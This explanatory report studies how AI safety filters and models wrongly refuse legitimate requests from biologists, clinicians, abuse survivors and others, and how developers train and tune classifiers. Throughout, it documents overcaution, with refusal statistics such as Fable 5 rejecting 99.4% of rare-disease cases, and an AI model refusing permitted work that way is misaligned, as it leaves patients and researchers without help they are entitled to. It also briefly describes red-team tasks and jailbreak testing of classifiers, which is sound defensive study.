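The team tested ten models in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that lets the model open files and run programs. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks, so its *J* would be below zero, which is worse than blocking at random.

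Most refusals came from the providers' filters, not the models. For example, GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused 4%. When a filter stops a task at the start, the agent can't open the file to find out whether the protein is a toxin or a treatment.

### How much of the gap is built in

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describing a daily experience "of frustration" with frontier models. Five of the paper's researchers work for LatchBio, which provides biology software, and three work for American Wetware. Both firms have an interest in looser filters, and the benchmark's design favours the result they got.

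The specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were generally full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". A filter that reads only the request was bound to do badly on these tasks, so the benchmark can't show that filters in general stop more honest biologists than attackers. The result may be very different if an attacker names a toxin openly. In RefusalBench, where the target was visible in the prompt, most models refused dual-use requests more often than benign ones.

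The design does represent one important situation, in which a careful attacker disguises a request and an honest researcher, with nothing to hide, uses the normal words. In that situation, the filters heavily burdened researchers and provided little protection against the attacker.

Wintermute and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91 between a configuration's refusal rate on routine tasks and its rate on red-team tasks. They take this as a sign that surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. A simpler explanation is that some providers are stricter than others and refuse more of everything, which would produce the same correlation. OR-Bench found almost the same correlation, 0.89, between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. The 16 configurations also aren't independent, because eight use Anthropic's models and four use OpenAI's, and configurations from one provider may share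 a filter. The better evidence for the surface-text explanation is that refusals were more common on tasks with alarming words than on tasks with hidden hazards.

How many of the routine refusals were mistakes is also debatable. Wintermute and colleagues say the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that the benchmark measures how strict a system is. They argue that refusing to help with a published method is stricter than the standard scientific journals apply. A developer could answer that publishing a method is different from adapting it to someone's own data and fixing each problem that comes up. Outsiders can't settle this by reading the tasks, because the team has published only two and restricts access to the rest for safety.

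### Whether reasoning helps

Wintermute and colleagues hope that an agent that examines the biology will do better than a filter that reads the words. To test this, they asked agents to judge whether each task should be accepted or refused, without performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks when asked only to judge them, compared with 13% when given the tasks to perform.

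That gain is small, and it seems to have come with more refusals of routine tasks. GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of them in this version, compared with 4% before, not counting those its provider blocked. Asking a model whether a request is dangerous may just make it more likely to refuse any request. The researchers call the result preliminary because the providers' filters stopped so many tasks that few reached the models.

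In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio later tested six publicly downloadable classifiers on 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones, with the data files pasted into the text. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the most accurate. It caught 76% of the red-team tasks but also blocked 55% of the routine ones. Its overall accuracy was 58%, compared with 55% for a filter that never blocked anything.

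Changing the threshold would not have fixed Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French company Mistral. On average, it scored the legitimate tasks as more dangerous (0.072) than the threats (0.005). At the lowest threshold LatchBio tried, it caught 24% of the threats and blocked more than half of the legitimate tasks.

The tasks blocked most often all involved a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six classifiers blocked a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes' genes, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. The categories they assigned often made no sense. One classifier labelled the mosquito project "Sexual Content". Llama Guard 4 cited its weapons category 34 times on honest tasks and three times on threats. It caught most of the threats under a category for abusing code, apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. Honest biologists send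 such files too, so its 76% score doesn't show that it recognised dangerous biology.

One of the six, gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning, and longer reasoning helped it find hidden dangers but also reasons to refuse harmless work. On the threats, its correct decisions came with a median of 343 words of reasoning, against 141 for its mistakes. On the honest tasks, its mistakes came with the longer reasoning (321 words against 202). For the malaria project, it correctly classed the purpose as defensive, then wrote that the design was specific enough to block anyway.

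The experiment provides little evidence about the filters on commercial models, which have several layers and often check the answer as well as the request. Most of the six classifiers were built for general safety, and only Llama Guard 4 lists biological weapons among its categories. None of them could run the software that a biologist would use to identify a sequence. Still, a small company building biology tools on an open model may have few alternatives to these classifiers.

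### A vaccine for Lassa fever

The diseases that filters associate with weapons are everyday medical problems in some countries. Lassa fever, a viral disease that can cause severe bleeding, occurs regularly in Nigeria. After a recent resurgence, the federal government asked researchers to develop vaccines. One Nigerian researcher, whose laboratory builds vaccines using phages (viruses that infect bacteria), decided to respond.

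The researcher planned to use reverse vaccinology, in which researchers start from a pathogen's genetic sequence and use a computer to look for fragments that might provoke a protective immune response. The researcher wanted to account for genetic differences between the strains circulating in Nigeria, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance. The researcher reports that ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited what they would provide. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher is now ready to attach the resulting fragments to phages and test them.

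This is one person's report, and it doesn't include the exact prompts or model versions, so nobody can tell which filter was triggered or whether another wording would have worked. But it fits the other evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest restricted prompts in BioTIER, and LatchBio's classifiers reacted most strongly to the names of diseases such as Ebola and malaria.

The refusals prevented nothing here, because another model provided the help, and an attacker could have switched models too. A developer might still defend them, since laboratories handle live Lassa virus at the highest level of containment and detailed knowledge of how its strains differ could interest an attacker. But they burden some countries more than others. Blocking questions about Lassa virus hardly inconveniences a laboratory in a country where the disease is rare, while in Nigeria it obstructs work that the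 government has asked for. To detect this, the developer would have to measure the block rate for people who work on the diseases of a particular region, because the rate for biologists as a whole would not show it.

### Where the two fields differ

Incident responders and vaccine researchers both run into filters because the material they have to show the model is alarming. An intrusion log contains attack commands, and a vaccine project starts from a pathogen's genome. In both cases described in detail here, the user turned to an open-weight Chinese model and got the work done.

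A more capable filter could probably help biologists more than security professionals. In many of the BioSecBench-Refusal tasks, the danger is in the attached data, so software that identified the protein could distinguish a request to make a toxin from a request to make its antidote. This would not help with every task, because a vaccine designer and a weapon maker might submit the same Lassa genome. In cybersecurity, closer reading helps less often, because exploit code doesn't show whether the computer's owner has agreed to its use.

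Biologists can also wait longer than security professionals for a person to review a request. A week's delay is manageable in a two-year project, but an organisation with an intruder on its network can't wait that long.

Belonging to the profession proves less in biology than in security. The users in Anthropic's five worrying biology cases were scientists, so knowing that someone is a trained virologist doesn't rule out that they are one of the people a developer most needs to stop. A penetration tester can show a contract naming the systems to be tested, which is closer to what the developer needs to know.

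A missed attack can also do far more harm in biology, where a single success could start an epidemic. Under the cost rule, a developer could reasonably block a larger share of honest virologists than of honest incident responders. This justifies caution only where an answer would help an attacker, so it doesn't justify refusing to explain what a *k*-mer is or stopping a diagnostic test because its name includes "Ebola".

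## What happens to clinicians, patients and people in unusual circumstances

By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but the rate was much higher for ordinary health questions. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues typed 500 questions from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of health searches, into the model's web interface in the four days before Anthropic suspended it. The filter sent 243 of the questions (48.6%) to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and cut off another 21 answers partway through.

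| Kind of question | Sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79.3%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68.0%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26.3%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment, on any subject | 1 of 55 (1.8%) |

Anthropic built the filter to catch help with biological and chemical weapons, a subject that shares much of its vocabulary with cancer and infection. All ten questions containing the word "spread" fell back, as did "Can you survive ovarian cancer?", but "Does a lump mean cancer?" got a full answer. Questions about treatment mostly passed, possibly because they tend to mention symptoms instead of diseases, though the study can't separate the effects of wording and subject.

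Most of the rerouted patients probably got an answer. The researchers didn't record Opus 4.8's replies, but it refused almost no medical questions in other tests. The 21 interrupted answers are more worrying, because a reader may get an alarming statement without the qualification that was about to follow. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same 500 questions, but Fable 5 had rerouted only 25 of those, so a patient who tried both would usually have got an answer from at least one.

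### Diagnosing rare diseases

Doctors who used Fable 5 through other software could fare worse. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model through the API, the connection that programs use. They gave it 1,122 cases from RareBench, each a list of a patient's symptoms, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the cases (99.4%), while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none.

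These refusals came back empty, and the API did not fall back to another model. It named Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals across the study's tests. A hospital that had built a diagnostic tool on the API would have had to arrange its own fallback.

The original prompt described the model as assisting a specialist physician. When the researchers removed that description and tried the refused cases again, Fable 5 answered 104 of them (9.3%). It may have answered some of those by chance, since the researchers didn't also retry them with the original prompt.

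Okonkwo and colleagues think the disease had the most effect on whether the filter refused. Refusal rates ranged from 48.8% to 99.7% across RareBench's four collections, and the highest was in the collection made up mostly of inherited metabolic disorders of childhood. The paper reports these rates for the original prompt, but they correspond to 1,011 refusals, which is the total for the reworded prompt. With the original prompt, the filter blocked nearly everything, whatever the disease.

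Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The published shares imply that it refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. This matches the pattern in the consumer questions, where it answered questions about treatment but refused those about biology. RareBench doesn't fit the pattern, because naming a patient's disease is a highly clinical task.

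Both studies predate an August 2026 change that let more clinical questions through, and both describe an unusually broad filter. Medical questions don't have to cause many refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, with none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu.

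### Overdose, drugs and self-harm

An emergency doctor needs to know what dose of a drug is lethal in order to treat someone who has taken it. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, includes safe questions of this type, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine.

The largest set of refusal rates on such subjects is hard to use. It comes from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite harmful health prompts as harmless ones and kept the 31,920 that most of seven moderation models let through. On the hardest 1,000, GPT-5 refused 77.5% of prompts about self-harm and 60.0% of those about drug abuse. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 36.6% and 53.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused almost nothing.

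Those rates are high because the hard set contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models refused. Many of the prompts also don't sound like questions a real person would ask. One asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean making skin images suggest a melanoma that isn't there. The benchmark counts this prompt as harmless, but 15 models refused it, and a doctor might agree with the refusals. The results are better evidence of differences in where developers draw the line than of how often their models refuse clinicians.

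Questions about self-harm are hard to filter because the person asking may be the person at risk. A mother who asks how teenagers hide self-harm probably wants to notice it, but her daughter might ask the same question to hide it. Health-ORSC-Bench reports a single rate for self-harm prompts and doesn't separate carers from the people they care for, so it can't show how often a filter blocks carers.

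Loosening the filter for her would put people in crisis at greater risk. *Between Help and Harm* found that when people in crisis asked indirectly, for instance by requesting information about methods, models often gave neutral or even instructional answers, although they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. A developer that tightened its filter to catch these messages would also stop more carers.

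Refusing may not be the safe choice when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested eight models on three collections of such messages. Adding a clinician-written protocol to the prompt significantly reduced the risk in the replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and it also made the models that refused most often refuse less. But fewer refusals didn't always mean better answers. With another prompt, a small Llama model's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2% while its replies became riskier.

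The wording of a refusal can add to the harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that refusals about suicide and self-harm were more empathetic than refusals on other subjects but still partly judgmental, contrary to clinical guidance. People interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, said that being misread is a form of invalidation. A mental health professional in the study considered a refusal to tell someone where to find methamphetamine. She said a clinician would ask why the person wanted it, and might learn that a landlord had offered to forgive the rent in exchange for the drug.

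### Survivors asking about tracking devices

Someone who suspects a former partner has hidden a GPS tracker in their car needs to know where people hide trackers, and the former partner would find the same information useful.

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, collected 193 questions about spyware, hijacked accounts and similar abuse from published interviews, Reddit and Quora. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The models attempted every survivor's question, but experts rated 86% of the 268 answers they checked as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. Eighty answers lacked a needed warning that changing a setting or cutting off access could provoke the abuser.

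This doesn't show that models never wrongly block survivors. Every prompt to the two general-purpose models began by saying that the user was a victim of abuse, which a frightened person typing a quick question might leave out. The researchers also used that preface for 54 questions that seemed to come from would-be abusers, including one asking for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four models answered some of these, so an unverified claim to be a victim did not keep abusers out. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds, though that figure seems to rest on only six questions.

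For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) entered 50 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking into the public websites of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two survivor chatbots. Four of the five gave relevant answers to between 88% and 96% of the questions. A bare refusal would presumably have counted as irrelevant, so each of those four refused at most about one question in eight. Unsafe advice was again a bigger problem than refusal, since 19.6% of all replies contained advice that could endanger the victim or destroy evidence, such as smashing a tracker as soon as it is found.

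The same study gives a rare estimate of a base rate. Its software classified 2,797 of the forum's questions about this kind of abuse as coming from victims and 242, or about 8% of the total, as reflecting abusive intent. By the cost rule, refusing all of them would make sense only if helping one abuser did more than about 11.6 times as much harm as turning away one victim. The abusive share must vary a great deal by question. Victims probably ask most of the questions about how to find spyware, but not most of those about how to install it unnoticed. A forum for victims may also attract fewer abusers than a private chatbot does.

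Both studies tested requests for practical help with technology. They don't cover survivors who want help writing about the violence itself, in a police statement or a memoir, where the user has to supply the disturbing text.

### Rules that may not deserve obedience

The tenant locked out by a landlord is asking for help to get round a rule, or at least someone's authority. *Blind Refusal* tests whether models consider if the rule deserves to be followed. Its 1,290 invented cases involve 19 kinds of authority, including national governments, landlords and the algorithms that run online platforms. In some cases, whoever made the rule had no right to make it. In others, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. The rest are control cases, in which the rule is fair and a model should decline.

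A language model wrote the cases as informal pleas for help. Automated checks then removed cases where a moderate, impartial reader wouldn't immediately see the injustice. They also removed cases where the user's plan gave the model a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. The researchers ran the remaining cases on 18 model configurations, and another model judged whether each reply contained advice the user could act on.

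Models gave such advice in 24.6% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience and in 4.2% of the control cases. They therefore took some account of whether the rule was legitimate, but not much. In more than half of their refusals, they first discussed the rule's legitimacy.

Dual-use knowledge explains only some of these refusals. The researchers marked every case in which a useful answer would require knowledge that is dangerous in its own right, which covered 57.4% of the unfair-rule cases. Models still declined 59.6% of the others. Together with the overall rate, this implies that they declined about 87% of the dual-use cases.

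Being more permissive didn't make a model better at telling unfair-rule cases from control cases. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the unfair-rule cases but also with 33.5% of the control cases, while the GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the unfair-rule cases.

Not all of these refusals are mistakes. The people in the cases always want to evade the rule rather than challenge it formally, so a reply that explained how to complain to a housing authority counted as unhelpful, though for some tenants that would be the best advice. The cases also establish the injustice through the user's own account, which a real landlord might dispute. The 75.4% refusal rate covers all refusals to help people break bad rules, including those that were not wrongful blocks.

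### Dialect and identity

Filters can also treat people differently because of how they write. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied tweets that people had labelled for training hate-speech detectors. Tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive. Detectors trained on these tweets learned the same bias, and were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by people who identified themselves as African American. Labellers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. More data from the same labellers would not have fixed the bias, because they would have made the same mistakes.

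Later evidence suggests that unusual phrasing still causes errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used *CARES*, a test with more than 18,000 medical prompts, and found that many leading models refused safe questions that were atypically phrased. *CARES* doesn't test dialect, though, and it can't show whether the gap from 2019 persists in current filters.

Another bias depends on whom a text is about. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxic language from hateful posts while keeping the meaning. A moderator might want this, as might someone trying to show a colleague what a stranger had sent them. On three English collections, the models refused or added a lecture between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time.

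The researchers then compared each group's share of the refused posts with its share of all posts:

*R* = (share of refused posts) / (share of all posts)

Models refused posts about nationality 1.63 times as often as average, posts about religion 1.49 times as often, and posts about gender and sex 0.81 times as often. Swear words explain little of these differences, since only about a fifth of the refused posts in one collection contained any. Severity may explain more. The refused posts were generally more toxic than average, and the ratios don't adjust for that, so the abuse about nationality may have been worse.

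The ratios suggest that a person who is attacked for their religion, and pastes in the message to get help with it, is more likely than average to be refused. They don't show that models treat users of one nationality or religion worse than others, because nobody in the experiment stated their own.

### A photograph for the doctor

A refused question usually delays a patient, but other automated checks can do much more harm. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before an emergency video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. But the father's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software for detecting child sexual abuse flagged them.

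Two days later, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google provided his mobile service. He appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google turned him down. The police investigated him and concluded that he had committed no crime. He sent Google their report, but Google still didn't restore the account. Kashmir Hill, who told the story in the New York Times in August 2022, also found a father in Houston with a very similar experience.

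The software was an image scanner rather than a language model filter, but the case shows how much the harm from a false positive depends on what the company does next. Google has good reason to scan for such images, and US law requires it to report any apparent abuse it finds, but neither explains why Google kept the account closed after the police had cleared its owner. An official finding of innocence is about the strongest evidence an ordinary person can offer, and few people wrongly flagged by a filter will have evidence that strong.

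### Why these users are hard to test for and help

A developer can hire penetration testers to test its filter, but it is much harder to recruit people whose partners are spying on them. Prakash and colleagues relied on published questions partly because working with survivors on real situations might traumatise them again. Forum posts avoid that risk, but researchers have to guess from a few sentences which posters are victims and which are abusers. *Blind Refusal* uses invented cases, which avoid both problems but can't show how often people ask such things.

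Explaining their situation doesn't reliably help these users either, because models react differently and a user can't know which reaction to expect. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models with questions about eating disorders. A false claim to be a professional made Qwen much more willing to answer, while Gemma kept refusing as before. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt mentioned legal authority. Campbell and colleagues had found much the same with claims of permission in cybersecurity.

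Clinicians have a licence that a developer could check, and hospitals could supply realistic questions for a test. For survivors, the nearest equivalent is an organisation that already knows them. A clinic for people abused through technology could give developers typical questions with personal details removed, or ask a model questions on a client's behalf. Prakash and colleagues know of only three such clinics in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison.

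## Training the filter and setting its threshold

A developer that has collected honest requests from incident responders, clinicians or virologists can use them to train the classifier or to choose its threshold. Of these two uses, only training changes which requests score higher than others.

Moving the threshold can't correct a bad ranking. In June 2026 an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 exam questions to Fable 5. The filter blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 of the 15 on virology, and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With so few questions, the gap between the two biology subjects may be due to chance. But if the classifier scored the high-school biology questions higher than the virology ones, a higher threshold would have let the virology questions through first.

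### Training from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method and includes an example constitution about chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers obtaining, making and delivering the most tightly restricted chemicals. Its harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries work, and subjects unrelated to chemistry. It also includes crimes such as hacking, which this classifier is meant to ignore. Several harmless entries, such as purifying natural gas or getting into a college laboratory, use words from the harmful list in innocent senses.

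A language model without safety training then writes requests to fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known tricks for getting past filters, so that the classifier does not associate harm with one way of writing. Finally, they add ordinary harmless requests and train a small language model on the whole collection.

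The harmless rules also help to catch attacks. Adding examples written from them improved the classifier's robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the pool of ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues hold wrongful blocks below a fixed limit, so if harmless chemistry questions get high scores, the threshold has to be high as well, and more attacks pass under it. Training on the added examples lowers those scores, which allows a lower threshold that catches more attacks.

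An early version of the system, built for a contest in which outsiders tried to break it, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the rules defining harmless content, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. A later version refused about 1.74% and blocked more of the attacks saved from the contest, although nobody in the contest had tried to defeat that version.

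For a profession that the filter often blocks, the developer can write a rule describing its work, generate examples, retrain, and see what the filter still blocks. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that the previous version tended to refuse. But somebody has to think of a use before writing a rule for it. The examples also come from a model, and a generated question from an incident responder may be much tidier than a real one with 300 lines of log pasted into it.

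Examples close to the boundary are useful only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues left out one batch of supposedly benign examples because the examples were so similar to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier. A developer training a classifier on virology will need virologists to check the labels.

Anthropic used the same method to cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026. It reported that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no figure for missed attacks, so outsiders can't tell how the change affected safety. Reductions like this can also reflect policy changes. Anthropic attributes part of Fable 5.1's 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

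### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusals of harmful prompts and of their harmless lookalikes during safety training, and found that they rose and fell together. The explanation lies in the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how changing each of the model's settings would change its output. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing prompt *x*. A small training step of size η that makes the model likelier to refuse a harmful prompt *x* changes the log-probability of refusing a lookalike *x*′ by about

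η · *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′)

If the two prompts have similar gradients, this product is large and positive, and the model learns to refuse both. Training it to answer *x*′ counteracts this, but also weakens its refusal of *x* unless it learns to treat the two prompts differently. The study adds a training stage meant to make the gradients less similar, and reports less over-refusal without a loss of safety.

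López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show how far refusals can spread beyond the requests a model is trained to refuse. They wanted a small model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general tests of harmful prompts, its average rate of unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%.

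The team then had a generator turn each harmful training prompt into a pair on the same topic, one to refuse and one to answer. It tested the result on 1,539 pairs made from a separate set of prompts. Training with pairs cut refusals of the harmless versions from 32.9% to 4.2% and raised Youden's *J* from 0.59 to 0.84, but the share of harmful versions that got through rose by half, from 8.1% to 12.3%.

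If one in 100 requests near the boundary is harmful, the new model does less damage overall unless a missed attack is more than about 685 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Many developers would accept that trade-off when filtering requests for political persuasion, but they might not when filtering requests for help with a pandemic virus.

In the same experiments, the researchers found a problem with automatically written training data. To get examples of refusals, they instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt and kept the replies that another model confirmed as refusals. The first attempt failed for 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Discarding them would have removed what may be the hardest cases, so the researchers retried with stronger instructions until only 79 were left. A developer generating harmless examples should also check for failed prompts, because the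 honest requests that a model refuses during data generation are the most important ones for training the filter.

### What FalseReject achieved

FalseReject is a training set as well as a test. To make its roughly 15,000 training examples, Zhang and colleagues took people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts and had one model write alarming but harmless prompts about them. A second model judged whether each prompt was safe, and its comments were fed back to the first model. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check found it harmless.

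The training answers follow a set form. They distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answer the safe one in detail, and warn about the other. Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones and used the mixture to fine-tune five small models, starting from versions with no earlier safety training. The results for Llama 3 8B were typical:

| Training data | Safe replies to harmful prompts (StrongREJECT) | Useful replies to harmless prompts (OR-Bench, hard set) | Useful replies to harmless prompts (FalseReject) |
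|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 99.4% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| General instructions and FalseReject | 99.7% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning examples | 38.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Reasoning examples and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model trained on general instructions became more useful without becoming less safe. The reasoning model had answered nearly everything, including most harmful prompts, and became more cautious after training on FalseReject. The trained models were also no easier to manipulate with several known attacks.

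These results probably overstate the gain. They use the useful safety rate, which counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that learned to answer every prompt in FalseReject's set format could score close to 100% on both, even if it gave an incident responder only a general explanation and a warning. FalseReject's own test also came from the same process as the training data, and the gain there was about twice as large as on OR-Bench. López-Ávila and colleagues measured plain refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts and found a loss of safety, as Xue and colleagues did on one of their harmful sets, so a developer should expect some loss and measure it.

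### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system, published in January 2026, runs two checks on an exchange and combines their scores.

A linear probe reads the model's activations as the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on one open model a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

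The probe is trained to avoid false alarms. Training averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't flag an answer, and gives most weight to the points where its harm scores are highest. An answer that starts innocently and turns dangerous therefore doesn't train the probe to flag the innocent opening, while a single high score in a harmless answer is penalized heavily. This suits a filter that runs while a reply is being written, because one flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

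If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose, which reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*₁ + 0.45 · *z*₂

Here *z*₁ comes from the probe and *z*₂ from the classifier. Both are logits, which the function σ converts to values between 0 and 1. If *z* is above the final threshold, the system stops the answer.

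Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the two make different mistakes. It could still hurt scientists, because the probe supplies more than half of the final score and Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Suppose a chemist's question gets a logit of 2 from the probe (0.88 after conversion) and −1 from the classifier (0.27). The combined logit is 0.65, or 0.66 after conversion, so the exchange is rated more harmful than harmless even though the classifier, the stronger of the two, gave it a low score.

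In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the system scored real traffic without acting on the results, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any version. But a single discovery is weak evidence for ranking the versions, because it is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the previous generation's measured rate of 0.019.

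### Why 0.05% and 0.38% are different kinds of figure

The new system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the two numbers measure different things:

| | 0.38% (2025) | 0.05% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Additional refusals compared with the same model without classifiers | Everything the system flagged |
| Out of | 5,000 sampled conversations | All queries in a month of traffic |
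| Subject of the filter | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The 2025 figure is based on about 19 conversations. A conversation of ten queries has ten chances to be flagged, so a rate of 0.05% per query could affect up to 0.5% of such conversations. Anthropic's post describes the figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, in which case the rate of wrongful blocks was below 0.05%.

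Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates on production queries for each system they built. Their version of the previous generation refused 0.073%, so by this closer comparison the final system's refusal rate was about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute to run.

Neither headline figure measures how often a group of users is blocked. Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4%, nine times the general increase. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26% on the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA.

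Much of the error on advanced chemistry is probably reducible, because larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues don't give equivalent rates for the new system, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether chemists benefited as much as other users.

### Weighting the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a classifier can do well while failing a small group completely. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) defines it, if *L*ᵍ(θ) is the average loss on group *g* when the classifier has settings θ, training looks for

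min over θ of [ max over *g* of *L*ᵍ(θ) ]

If the classifier makes most of its errors on incident responders, their examples get more weight until another group becomes the worst served.

The method assumes that the developer knows which group each example belongs to and has enough correctly labelled examples from each group. Every group needs harmful examples, or the classifier can reduce its loss by allowing everything that looks like that group's work. If responders and intruders send identical questions, the responders' error may stay the highest no matter how much weight their examples get, while the training makes the classifier worse for everyone else.

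A developer often doesn't know who wrote an example. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) replaces definite group membership with a probability, so a question with a 70% chance of coming from a responder counts as 0.7 of an example for that group.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a method that needs no group labels, only a minimum group size. If every group makes up at least 1% of 10,000 training examples, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the 100 largest losses in the whole set. Reducing that average therefore protects every group, including ones nobody has thought of.

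This method is attractive for protecting tenants and abuse survivors, who are hard to identify, but the largest losses also include mislabelled examples. If 1% of the labels are wrong, mislabelled examples alone could fill all 100 places. The method also can't protect a group that makes up one example in 100,000 unless the developer first collects more of its requests.

### What a score means for each group

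Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of harm in every group. If *s* is the score, then for each group *g*

P(harm | *s* = *p*, *g*) = *p*

An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 honest requests from general users and 10,000 from incident responders. It also receives 1,000 attacks, of which 980 come through general accounts and 20 through responders' accounts. Honest responders score much higher than other honest users because their questions contain attack code:

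| Share scoring above | Honest general users | Honest responders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 30% | 95% |
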